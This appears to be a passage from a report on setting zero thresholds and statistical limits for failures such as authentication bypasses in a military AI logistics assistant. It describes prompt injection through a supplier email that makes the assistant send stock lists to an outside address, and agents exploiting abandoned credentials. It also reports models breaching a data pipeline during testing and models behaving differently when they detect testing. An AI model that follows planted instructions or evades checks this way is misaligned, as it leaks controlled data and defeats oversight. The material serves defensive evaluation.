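Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, had a serious flaw in 2025 that let callers run their own code on the server without logging in. The developers fixed it in version 1.3.0, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers were known to exploit. A military command running an older version could have recorded no failed logins while an intruder controlled the server.

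Each connection between an agent and a tool gives intruders another possible way in. Many agents find and use outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which relies on OAuth for access. Each tool has to check the agent's token itself. If the ordering tool accepts any connection because its developers assumed only the agent would call it, an intruder can order tyres directly. Test software can have the same weakness. Before version 0.14.1, released in 2025, MCP Inspector, which developers use to test these connections, did not authenticate requests between its web page and the helper program that ran commands on the developer's computer.

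Shared credentials can make an agent's actions look like a person's. If a clerk gives an agent their own login to check three systems overnight, the logs will show the clerk working at that time. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, so that investigators can tell the two apart. Some agents can also ask users for more information during a task, but the MCP standard warns against using that feature to request sensitive information.

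The overnight login used a valid credential, so it is not a bypass unless the system was supposed to tell people and agents apart. A command should still count such cases separately, because an agent using the login of someone with wide access can do far more damage than its own account would allow.

### Zero trust

The department addresses unprotected internal connections mainly through zero trust. DoD's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) defines this as a security model in which an organisation assumes an attacker is already present and trusts its own network no more than any other. Its five tenets are to assume a hostile environment, presume a breach, always verify, scrutinize explicitly and analyse data from all sources together. The department applies them across seven areas: users, devices, applications, data, networks, automation and monitoring.

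Under zero trust, the database would check the search service's identity even if both ran on the same rack. The open model endpoint would violate zero trust no matter how well a firewall protected it. The "zero" is the amount of trust a user or program gets for being inside the network, not a threshold for failures, and a zero-trust system can still have authentication failures.

The department aims to reach its "target level" of zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2027, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026). DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, said that operating a zero-trust environment is difficult and that the forces responsible need training. The AI guide gives no zero-trust guidance specific to AI systems, so a programme has to apply the general rules to its models and agents.

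### When an agent misuses its own credentials

Suppose the command lets the assistant send email, and a supplier's message contains hidden instructions that STIG checks would miss. The instructions make the assistant email a list of low stocks to an outside address. The email service verifies that the assistant's token is genuine and that the assistant may send email, so it sends the list.

No authentication check failed, so the bypass count stays at zero. The permissions may also have worked as written, because the command allowed the assistant to send email. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has authority into using it on their behalf.

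The assistant gave the email service the proof of identity it required, so a stronger login would not have changed the outcome. There is still a case for calling the event a bypass, because the supplier got the service to send a message without ever proving an identity to it, which the login was supposed to prevent. But if the command counted these events together with real bypasses, engineers could not tell from a rise in the total whether to repair a login or limit the agent. Booth and colleagues also list prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model reads, separately from authentication.

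The better solution is to count harmful actions by authenticated agents separately. Narrower permissions can reduce the harm. If the assistant's token had let it write only to government addresses, the email service would have refused the message. But planted instructions could still mislead the assistant into sending the wrong figures to a colleague.

The classification can depend on what the agent does next. If it finds a forgotten password in a file and uses it, the event involves a misused credential. If it reaches an administrative console that requires no login, the event is a bypass, even though the agent is the command's own software. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still exploit vulnerabilities or pick up abandoned credentials to achieve its goal.

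Harper describes a recent incident in which OpenAI models reportedly breached a data pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. He does not explain how the models got in, so the incident cannot be used as an example of an authentication bypass. Stanton concluded from the incident that the defences are the same whether or not anyone intended the intrusion. The metric can likewise count an unauthenticated entry regardless of intent.

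### Three ways to count

"Authentication bypasses = 0" can refer to three different numbers.

| What the command counts | One unit | Who gathers the evidence | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in testing | A distinct weakness that would let someone in without the required proof | Developers, code reviewers and the independent assessor | The reviewers found no such flaw in the parts they examined |
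| Successful bypasses by a test team | A distinct route by which testers reached a protected function | Authorized testers who attack the system | That team did not get in with the time and access it had |
| Bypasses in live use | A session in which someone reached a protected function without the required proof | Administrators and the security operations centre | Nobody detected a bypass in the available logs |

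Suppose reviewers find three flaws in the assistant: an open model endpoint, a leftover local account and a console that accepts expired certificates. A test team then gets in through the endpoint and the local account, but cannot reach the console from where it starts. The live logs show no intrusions. The counts are 3 flaws found, 2 exploited in testing and 0 intrusions logged, and a report that gave only the last would make the system look much safer than it is.

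The appropriate response differs for each number. A command can delay fielding until engineers have repaired all three flaws and the testers have tried again. It should limit the number of flaws still open rather than the number ever found, because a limit on flaws found would give reviewers a reason not to look very hard. A bypass in live use stays in that year's count even after engineers repair the flaw, because someone has already had access.

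MITRE notes that manual methods, such as penetration testing, may be better than purely automated ones at finding missing authentication, and that automated code analysis generally has difficulty with custom login schemes. A clean automated scan is therefore weak evidence that an assistant with a custom login has no authentication bypasses.

Bypasses in a live system are hard to detect because they may produce no failed logins. Administrators can look for them by matching each request for a protected function to a valid login or service token. If the assistant handles 50,000 requests in a day and 49,994 have a match, administrators have to explain the other six. Five might be automatic status checks that need no login, which leaves one possible bypass to investigate.

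This method depends on keeping records of successful logins. The National Security Agency's zero trust guidance, *Visibility and Analytics Pillar*, recommends collecting logs from people and software and making them available to a security operations centre. To keep the volume manageable, it suggests forwarding authentication failures to the central analysis system and leaving out routine successful logins. That is reasonable for spotting password guessing, but the centre then lacks the login records it needs to find a bypass. The application's administrators would have to match requests to logins themselves or send the centre a daily list of unmatched requests.

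### What tests and audits have found in military systems

Few public results separate authentication bypasses from other access failures. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed reports of security tests on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. One test team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems still used their software's default passwords, which testers could look up online. The review is old and gives no failure rate for weapon systems in general.

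More recent audit evidence concerns financial systems. In an article sponsored by the identity company Okta, Federal News Network (2025) quotes the department's inspector general on the fiscal 2024 audit, which found that controls were insufficient to ensure proper access and remove it in time. The quoted findings do not include how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused them. A November 2024 memorandum required financial systems to connect to an identity provider by the end of fiscal 2025. Another DoD memorandum sets a 30 September 2026 deadline for connecting financial-reporting systems to an approved identity service. If both cover the same systems, the deadline slipped by a year.

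In most of these failures, the systems recognised the credentials as valid. The guessed password and the defaults were correct, and an employee who keeps access after changing jobs also logs in normally. A command with all three problems could report zero authentication bypasses under a narrow definition. If its list of required proofs ruled out passwords for administrators, the nine-second login would count as a bypass, but that employee's certificate would still work until someone removed the access.

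## What a count of zero proves

Suppose a command has decided what counts as a bypass, tries 300 times to get past the assistant's login, and fails every time. The 301st attempt could still succeed, but the result puts an upper limit on how often such attempts succeed.

### The limit after a clean test

Assume that every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that all n attempts fail is then

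(1 − p)^n

If p were 10%, 300 attempts would almost certainly have produced a bypass, so p is probably lower than that. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The upper limit is the value that gives a clean result exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, when n is above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication in a procedure.

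| Trials with no failures | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI, reports that none of 20 components wrongly passed a gate. It therefore gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-pass rate and compares this with a tolerance of 20% set in advance. A reader who saw only "0 out of 20" might have assumed a much lower limit.

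The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a team calculated limits this way for many systems, the true probability would be above the limit for no more than about one system in 20. The chance that a particular system is below its limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what else the team knows. If the same login page has worked for years elsewhere, its true failure probability is probably far below the 26% that ten clean tests allow. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such knowledge in the estimate, and warns that using a deliberately cautious limit in a later decision can lead to a worse choice. For example, a command that planned for 26 bypasses in every 100 attempts might cancel a good tool.

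One bypass in 300 attempts raises the upper limit on the bypass rate only to about 1.6%, from 1% with no bypasses. The bypass is serious mainly because an attacker could repeat it.

### Rare failures

A test can be large enough to detect common failures and still be nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a system with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

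| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts for testing language models, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A system that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would usually record zero failures on either one.

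A command can also use these figures to choose between two estimates of a failure rate. If officials are unsure whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 trials without a failure multiply the odds in favour of 0.5% by about 14. If they are unsure between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same trials multiply the odds in favour of 0.05% by only 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks without a failure are good evidence about common failures, but that below a certain failure rate no affordable benchmark is large enough, so evaluators need another kind of evidence.

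### Clean days

A live system has no fixed number of attempts, so a command may prefer to count days. If events happen at a constant average rate of r a day, the chance of none in T days is e^(−rT). Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit of

r ≈ 3/T a day

After a year with no events, the 95% upper limit on the average rate is about three events a year, so a system that averages two bypasses a year could easily have a year with none. A command needs three clean years to support a claim of fewer than one event a year on average. Thirty clean days support only a claim of fewer than one event every ten days on average, although a monthly report would show the same count of zero.

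The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If a supplier replaces the assistant's model in July, the failure-free days before then are weak evidence about any failure that depends on the model. They may still be useful evidence about the login page, if nobody changed it.

### Failures that the monitoring misses

So far the formulas assume that someone notices every failure. If monitoring catches only a fraction d of them, the chance that a trial both fails and appears in the count is p × d. The upper limit becomes

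p ≈ 3/(nd)

For 1,000 clean trials, the limit depends on d as follows:

| Share of failures that monitoring catches | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 0% | None |

With no monitoring, the count would be zero whether the system failed never or every time, so it proves nothing.

Average d can be high even when d is zero for some cases. For example, a search of location logs that skips short requests has d = 0 for those requests, no matter how many long ones it finds.

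A command can estimate d by planting failures. Administrators could send 20 dummy requests, with no real records in them, to an unapproved region without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff report 16 of them, d is about 0.8, and 1,000 clean trials support a limit of about 0.38%. If they report all 20, d could still be as low as 0.86, because the formula for a clean test applies to the monitoring too and allows a miss rate of up to 14%.

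Planted events also need to resemble real ones. Testing the staff with twenty obvious requests to Ireland would show little about whether they would notice a backup job copying files there.

### One setting, thousands of requests

The assistant handles 50,000 requests a day, or about 18 million a year. If a year's requests all stayed in the approved region, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one out-of-region request in 6 million. That limit is far too optimistic because the requests are not independent. They all follow the same routing setting, so they will tend to stay in the region until somebody changes it, and then hundreds may leave within hours.

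In this case, it is better to treat each configuration change as one trial. If administrators made 40 changes during the year and none sent data abroad, the upper limit on the chance that a change will do so is about 7%. That figure is more useful to a command that wants to know whether the next change is safe.

Test suites for language models have a similar problem, because their authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of trials by

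1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always the same). With groups of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends also reporting a limit from a model built for grouped data.

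Individual prompts can also differ greatly in how often they produce failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered each prompt three times. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers failed. A small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and several failed all three times. Three answers without a failure rule out only a failure probability above 63% for that prompt, so some prompts that looked safe may fail often.

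### An attacker who chooses the input

Suppose the login page has a flaw that makes it accept any certificate with an extremely long name. Testers try 3,000 invalid certificates with names of ordinary length, and the page rejects them all. The upper limit of 0.1% is correct for certificates like those. An attacker who discovers the flaw will send only certificates with long names and get in every time.

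Kaur makes the same point in general terms. A clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. There is usually no reason to think an attacker's inputs are like the testers', because attackers look for inputs the testers left out. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent. For instance, an error message that mentions the certificate's name may suggest what to try next.

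Skilled testers work the same way, so a hundred probes by one test team do not count as a hundred trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. For one trial with no failures, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, which is too high to be useful.

A team's failure to break in can still be strong evidence, but the calculation has to start from how likely the team was to find a way in if one existed. Imagine 100 assistants, half of which have a bypass. A team that finds 90% of existing bypasses would miss five and report 55 assistants as clean, including the 50 that really are. If the team reports that it found nothing, the chance that an assistant has a bypass therefore falls from 50% to

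5/55 ≈ 9%

For a team that finds only 30% of bypasses, the chance falls to 35/85, or about 41%.

Kaur recommends estimating a team's success rate with a positive control, which means running the same test on a system known to have the weakness. The command could give the team a copy of the assistant with several planted flaws, without revealing how many. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

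The evaluators also need to know how often the test reports a problem in an acceptable system. If a test reports a problem in 90% of systems, whether good or bad, a report of no problems is not evidence that a system is good. False reports of bypasses are easier to catch than false reports of harmful answers, because someone can repeat the reported route and see whether it works. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, in which case the positive control would make a test of the model look more effective than it is.

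The strength of the evidence also depends on the team's resources. If a team with the source code and six weeks finds no way in, an outsider with a week and no source code will probably fail too. The same result is much weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service that can search for a year.

### Two hundred systems

A failure that is unlikely in one system can be likely somewhere in a large organisation. If each of 200 systems has a 1% chance of an event in a month, and the systems are independent, the chance that all of them stay clean is

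0.99^200 ≈ 13%

The organisation should expect about two events a month, even though each system would go more than eight years between events on average. For a 95% chance that none of the 200 systems has an event in a given month, each system's monthly chance of an event would have to be about 0.026%, or 1 in 3,900. To support a figure that low from clean records alone, all 200 systems would have to run for nearly five years without an event.

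If headquarters still receives only zeros for a year, then almost certainly either the 1% estimate is wrong or the reports are missing events. At a rate of 1%, the chance of a year of zeros is about one in 30 billion. Planted events would help show which explanation is right.

Headquarters could also make the opposite mistake by adding up the systems' separate upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining results from the rule of three makes them even more pessimistic. Suppose each of the 200 systems has passed 300 independent trials. Each system's upper limit is 1%, so the limits add up to two expected failures each time all the systems run once. But applying the rule to all 60,000 trials together gives an upper limit of only 0.01 expected failures for the same run.

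Systems that share a component are not independent. If the entire 1% risk comes from one identity service that all 200 systems use, none will fail in 99% of months, and all may fail in the remaining 1%. Their 200 failure-free records then provide about as much evidence on that risk as a single record.

### Batches that pass with a clean sample

Since the 1980s, the US military has required zero failures in samples of the goods it buys. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994) reports that government inspectors checked every item before the Second World War. In 1942 the Army introduced tables for checking random samples instead, with an "acceptable quality level" that allowed some defects. Under later plans, inspectors might accept a batch with three defects in the sample and reject one with four.

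These plans led suppliers to believe that the department would tolerate substandard goods, and Congress and the public to believe that it would willingly pay for defective ones. In October 1986 the department told its offices to remove permitted defect levels from specifications. A July 1987 directive let them continue sampling, provided they accepted a batch only if its sample had no defects. The offices had worked differently for almost 40 years and had little guidance on the new plans, so contractors and government staff often checked every item instead, at considerable cost.

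The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996) explains how to use zero-acceptance plans, and the department reactivated it in June 2014. Under the standard, a batch is acceptable only if inspectors find no nonconforming units in a random sample of the required size. ASTM, a standards organisation, publishes a guide based on the same plans, which excludes destructive tests and products that inspectors cannot check one by one.

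A batch can pass such a plan and still contain defects. Take a batch of 1,000 connectors, ten of them defective, from which an inspector picks 50 at random. The chance that the sample misses the first defective connector is 950/1,000. If it does, the chance that it also misses the second is 949/999, and so on for all ten:

950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 60%

So the batch will probably pass, with all ten defective connectors in it.

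*Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*, a 1999 article by the Army quality specialists Liuzza and Pap, defends the plans but rejects the idea that no defects in the sample means no defects in the batch. According to the article, the department is willing to accept roughly 1 to 100 defective items per million. At 100 per million, a sample of 50 would contain a defect only about once in 200 inspections, so finding one strongly suggests that the batch is worse than that. A clean sample of 50 is far less informative, because the upper limit on the defect rate is still almost 6%. It would take about 30,000 clean items to support a limit of 100 per million. Liuzza and Pap describe accepting a batch after a clean sample as giving the contractor the benefit of the doubt.

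Critics object that zero-acceptance plans are worse at distinguishing good batches from bad ones. A comparison of two plans for large batches supports them:

| Plan | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% defective | Chance of accepting a batch with 1% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect 59, allow no defects | 5% | 55% |
| Inspect 153, allow up to three | 5% | 93% |

The two plans stop bad batches equally well. The zero-acceptance plan rejects many more of the better ones, but inspectors check fewer than half as many items. Requiring zero defects is not strict in itself, since a supplier could pass most batches by having inspectors check only two or three items.

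Liuzza and Pap concede that other plans can discriminate better, but they say the department chose zero because suppliers had taken the defects allowed in inspection as the real standard, even though contracts required every item to conform. Under the new policy, "every nonconformance requires action", though the action need not be rejection. The department withholds acceptance while the contractor responds, and the two sides may negotiate a waiver, since even a very good process can produce an occasional defect. Under the 1996 standard, each failure is likewise meant to prompt correction and improvement.

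Under the standard, sampling is second best to evidence that a manufacturer controls the process well enough to prevent defects. Liuzza and Pap call samples "a fairly weak set of evidence" by comparison. For the logistics assistant, evidence of such control would be a verified network design with no route out of the approved region, which would also cover requests that nobody has sent yet.

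## How a threshold is chosen: zero, a rate or a score

A programme should set the number in a threshold after making most of the decisions that number depends on, such as what counts as a failure and how much evidence to collect.

### From a harm to a rule

The steps below use authentication bypasses on the logistics assistant as the example.

1. Name the harm. A stranger could read controlled unclassified information (CUI) or change stock figures. Starting from the harm stops the programme from counting whatever its tools already record, such as failed logins, which mostly show that the login page works.
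2. Define the event, precisely enough that two people who apply the definition to the same log get the same count.
3. Fix the boundary and the period. The boundary takes in the model endpoint and the administrative consoles as well as the clerks' login page. The period is a calendar year, so a repair in March does not erase an event in February.
4. Choose the evidence, such as a daily match of requests to logins, and decide what to report when logs are missing.
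5. Choose zero, a rate or a score.
6. Name the person who may waive the rule, and say what a waiver can cover and for how long.
7. State the response to one event, with a time limit and someone responsible for it.

Choosing between zero, a rate and a score takes the most judgement. Zero suits a failure that could do serious and lasting harm the first time, that an attacker could repeat, and that engineers can prevent by design. A rate suits failures that are bound to happen and do limited harm each time, so the total matters more than any single failure. A score suits a collection of weak signs, none of which would justify stopping the system on its own.

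| Measure for the assistant | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypasses | Zero | One intruder could copy the whole database |
| Wrong stock figures | Rate | Every model makes some errors, and a clerk can often catch them |
| Time out of service | Rate | Short outages do little harm, but long ones add up |
| Patching speed, staff training and quality of documentation | Score | Together they help managers decide where to spend money |

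Writing down the response to a missed threshold often changes which threshold is chosen. Suppose the authorizing official (AO) admits that nobody would shut anything down over one misdirected error message. A zero threshold for such messages would then go unenforced, and staff would learn that zero thresholds are negotiable. The programme could instead set a monthly limit on error messages and keep the zero threshold for readable supply records.

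Several people have to agree on the threshold. Under DoD's 2022 instruction, the mission owner, system owner and information owner share responsibility for defining security requirements. The system owner develops the monitoring strategy, and the authorizing official (AO) approves the test plan. A threshold that the system owner writes alone may depend on evidence the testers never planned to collect.

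Kapusta and colleagues propose a similar order for assuring military AI. Before testing, developers write down the claims the system must satisfy, then the kinds of evidence they need and the criteria reviewers will use to accept it. The order matters because a team that has already seen a 4% error rate can easily decide that 5% is acceptable. The proposal leaves the criteria to each system's developers, so a command that follows it should have someone else approve the limits before testing begins.

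### A finished rule for authentication bypasses

With illustrative time limits, the rule for the assistant could look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Harm | Someone reads CUI or changes supply records without proving their identity |
| Event | One session in which a person or program reaches a function on the protected list without the proof that the list demands |
| Boundary | Everything inside the assistant's authorization boundary, including the model endpoint, the search index and the administrative consoles |
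| Period | 1 January to 31 December |
| Evidence | Administrators match every request to a login each day and explain any unmatched request within two working days. Testers plant ten bypasses every six months |
| Missing evidence | A day with incomplete logs goes into the report as "unknown" |
| Threshold | Zero |
| Waiver | The AO can approve an emergency account in advance, for up to 30 days. Nobody can remove an event after it has happened |
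| Response | Administrators close the affected route within an hour of confirming the event and tell the AO. The route reopens once engineers have repaired the flaw and a separate team has failed to repeat the bypass |

The response closes one route and leaves the rest of the assistant running. Switching off the whole assistant would be simpler, but administrators might hesitate to confirm an event if doing so would leave two thousand clerks without the tool.

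The monthly report should give the exposure next to the count, because the AO learns far more from "no bypasses in 1.5 million matched requests, and staff found nine of the ten planted ones" than from "zero".

Software can enforce part of the rule before release. The U.S. Army's *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024) requires a certified pipeline, the chain of tools that builds and tests software, to provide default control gates and enforce thresholds. The assistant's pipeline could try every protected function without a login and block the release if any of them responds. A blocked release would fall under a separate rule for flaws found in testing, because no intruder has reached anything.

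### Why a model's own errors usually get a rate

The command can count wrong stock figures about as easily as bypasses, but a zero threshold for them would be breached on the first day. An assistant that handles 50,000 requests a day and is right 99.9% of the time gives 50 wrong answers a day. Because the threshold would be breached every day, a breach would not reveal that a new version of the model had doubled the number of errors.

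The technical reason, according to Kapusta and colleagues, is that developers cannot test a modern model under every condition, a tiny change in the input may change the output completely, and typically no formal theory guarantees the model's behaviour. An engineer who finds a missing login check can add it and confirm that it runs on every request, but correcting one wrong answer from a language model gives much less assurance that it will answer the next question correctly.

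A model can also meet a limit of zero errors by refusing to answer anything, which makes it useless. The command therefore needs to limit both refusals and errors, for example by requiring the assistant to answer at least 95% of reasonable questions and get at most 2% of its answers wrong. It may want a lower limit for the most serious errors, since naming the wrong depot could send a convoy to an empty warehouse, while a tyre count that is off by one does little harm.

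The programme should choose the size of the test together with the limit. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, and it asks the assistant 1,000 independent questions typical of its work. The assistant passes if it gets 12 or fewer wrong. Thirteen wrong answers would be an observed rate of only 1.3%, but an assistant with a true rate of 2% would get 13 or fewer wrong about 6% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass about four times in five, so a good one may occasionally need a second test, with new questions. If the limit for naming the wrong depot is 0.1%, the 3/n rule means the test needs about 3,000 questions, even if the assistant makes no such errors.

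The Department of War now requires limits of this general kind. Paragraph 3.6.e of its September 2026 software instruction, Instruction 8430.01, gives each military service and agency four duties for each "AI-enabled capability":

- determine the risks of that particular use and what it will take to reduce them
- define measurable performance benchmarks, in line with the department's AI policy and suitable standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology
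- verify before deployment that the benchmark results and the work to reduce risks are satisfactory
- monitor the benchmarks continuously while the capability is in operation.

The paragraph ties the benchmark to the use, so a supplier's score on a general knowledge test would not be enough for an assistant that reports stock levels. But the department sets no numbers and does not define "satisfactory". It also does not specify what happens when performance falls below a benchmark in operation, so the command still has to write its own response. As with the instruction's limits on which AI services staff may use, the scope is somewhat uncertain, because the paragraph is in a part on AI in software development. "Each AI-enabled capability" seems broad enough to include the logistics assistant, and assuming that it does has little downside for a command.

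### Rates for planted instructions

The threshold for prompt injection is harder to choose. An attacker can repeat a planted instruction that works, and a leak is permanent, which would favour zero. But engineers have no setting that makes a language model ignore every planted instruction.

Testers can measure a success rate instead. Suppose they send the assistant 2,000 supplier emails with planted instructions, and it follows 30 of them. The success rate is 1.5%. If an attacker sends 50 such emails, and each has the same independent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

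1 − 0.985^50 ≈ 53%

A low rate per attempt can therefore protect poorly against someone who keeps trying. A real attacker may succeed more often than the formula predicts, by learning from the replies, or less often, if administrators block the sender after the third email. A useful limit has to include the number of attempts, such as "at most 5% of simulated attackers succeed within 50 emails".

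The conditions of the test matter as much as the rate. A laboratory may test a model without the filters a customer will add, or with different tools. If a model can only write summaries, the worst result of following a planted instruction is a strange summary. The command should repeat the test on its own assistant, with the tools and defences the clerks will use, and again whenever the supplier replaces the model.

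### Zero thresholds on the controls around the model

Engineers can often prevent the consequences of a model's mistake even if they cannot prevent the mistake. The programme then sets an allowed failure rate for the model and requires zero failures from ordinary software that checks what the model tries to do.

| What the model might do | Control outside the model | Count that must stay at zero |
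|---|---|---|
| Follow a planted instruction to email stock lists to a stranger | The email service accepts only government addresses | Messages from the assistant delivered to any other address |
| Order 5,000 tyres instead of 50 | A named person approves every order above 100 tyres | Larger orders placed without approval |
| Show a clerk a record meant only for managers | The search service returns only records that the clerk's own account can open | Records returned beyond the clerk's permissions |

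Suppose that in the test with 2,000 emails, each of the 30 successful instructions made the assistant write to an outside address, and the email service refused all 30 messages. The model's failure rate is 1.5%, and the email service's failure count is zero. The command should watch both, because if a new model follows 15% of planted instructions, the email service has to stop ten times as many messages, and a count of zero would not show the increase.

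Thirty refusals are weak statistical evidence, since by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. But the address check is a short, fixed rule, so engineers can inspect it in a way that nobody can inspect a language model. They can read it, confirm that every message passes through it, and test unusual cases, such as an address that forwards mail elsewhere.

The department's software instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input. At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. A programme can turn this into a zero threshold by requiring, for example, that the number of AI-generated changes to the login code that go into use without a recorded approval be zero. That count would not show whether the reviewer read the code. Occasionally planting a flaw and checking whether the reviewer catches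 it would give some indication.

Controls stop only the failures they can detect, so a wrong figure sent to a colleague would still get through. The programme has to keep a rate threshold for such errors, and should probably not give the assistant any task in which one could be disastrous.

### Rules in which one failure decides

A programme with several measures has to combine them, and a weighted average can hide a serious failure. The 2022 instruction avoids this by rating a system according to the most severe threat to any component. That rating does not bar the system from use, however, because the AO can still accept the risk.

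Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a stricter version for outside reviewers of civilian AI. Reviewers examine 41 subcategories across five stages of a system's life, from its purpose to its monitoring. They mark each subcategory from 1 ("Lagging") to 4 ("Industry-Leading"), for the process the team followed and for the outcome. They then give each stage one of four ratings:

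| Rating for a stage | When reviewers give it |
|---|---|
| 1: inadequate access | They could not examine one of the subcategories |
| 2: below baseline expectations | The lowest mark is 1 |
| 3: meets baseline expectations | The lowest mark is 2 |
| 4: meets best practice | Every mark is 3 or 4 |

The lowest stage rating becomes the rating for the whole system. Take a system with top marks in 40 subcategories and "Lagging" in one. Its average mark is

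(40 × 4 + 1)/41 ≈ 3.93

which looks nearly perfect, but its overall rating is 2.

The scheme ranks inadequate access below a known failure. The same rule makes sense for a zero threshold, because a team could otherwise improve its result by withholding the logs.

The lowest-rating rule has two drawbacks. A team that repairs nine of its ten lagging subcategories gets the same overall rating as before, so managers also need the individual marks to see progress. The subcategories carry equal weight, so poor documentation of the modelling work lowers the rating as much as having no way to switch off a harmful model. Kim and colleagues, who describe their evidence as early, tried the framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. These trials did not test whether the lowest rating leads to better decisions than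 an average would.

One-failure rules work better when the list of decisive items is short and a failure on any one of them could do serious harm by itself. The remaining items can be combined into a score.

### A minimum score with items that nobody may defer

The department combines the two methods in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks the security of contractors' own computer systems. Implementation began on 10 November 2025, according to the US Transportation Command's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Implementation Plan*. If the assistant's developer keeps CUI on its office network, CMMC can apply to that network. The command's own systems still need the AO's authorization.

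Level 2 of the scheme has 110 security requirements, and a company that meets all of them scores 110, as the law firm McDermott explains. Under the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, assessors subtract points for each unmet requirement:

- 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI
- 3 points if the effect is specific and confined
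- 1 point if the effect is limited or indirect.

The regulation's lists put 42 requirements in the 5-point group, 14 in the 3-point group and 51 in the 1-point group. Multifactor authentication and encryption cost 3 or 5 points, depending on how much of the safeguard is missing. The last requirement, a system security plan, has no points because assessors cannot complete the assessment without one. The lowest possible score is therefore

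110 − (42 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 51 × 1) = −203

A company with gaps can receive a conditional status if it lists them in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M). The eCFR sets three conditions at Level 2. The score must be at least 0.8 of the number of requirements, which is 88 out of 110. No deferred requirement may be worth more than 1 point, except that a company may defer the encryption requirement if it uses encryption that lacks the government's validation, which costs 3 points. And the company may not defer any of these six items, whatever their value:

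- control of connections to external systems
- control of information on public systems
- the system security plan
- escorts for visitors
- logs of physical access
- management of physical access.

The following hypothetical companies show how the conditions interact.

| Unmet requirements | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 one-point requirements, none of them among the six | 90 | Yes |
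| 19 one-point requirements, none of them among the six, plus encryption that lacks validation | 88 | Yes |
| 23 one-point requirements, none of them among the six | 87 | No, the score is too low |
| 1 five-point requirement | 105 | No, the gap is too serious |
| Escorts for visitors | 109 | No, the item is among the six |

The company with 105 points fails, even though the company with 88 passes. In effect, CMMC sets a zero threshold for 63 of the 110 requirements: the 56 worth 3 or 5 points, multifactor authentication and the six listed items. The minimum score limits gaps only among the other 47.

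Five of the six listed items overlap with the basic safeguards of Level 1, where a company may defer nothing. An assessor who let a Level 2 company defer them would hold it to a lower standard on those items than a company with less sensitive information. Severity doesn't explain why these five are listed, since each is worth only 1 point.

The allowance is also temporary, because the conditional status expires unless a second assessment confirms within 180 days that the company has closed every gap. This partly addresses the worry that people use up whatever a rule permits, since a company that leaves its 20 easiest gaps open must still close them to keep its status.

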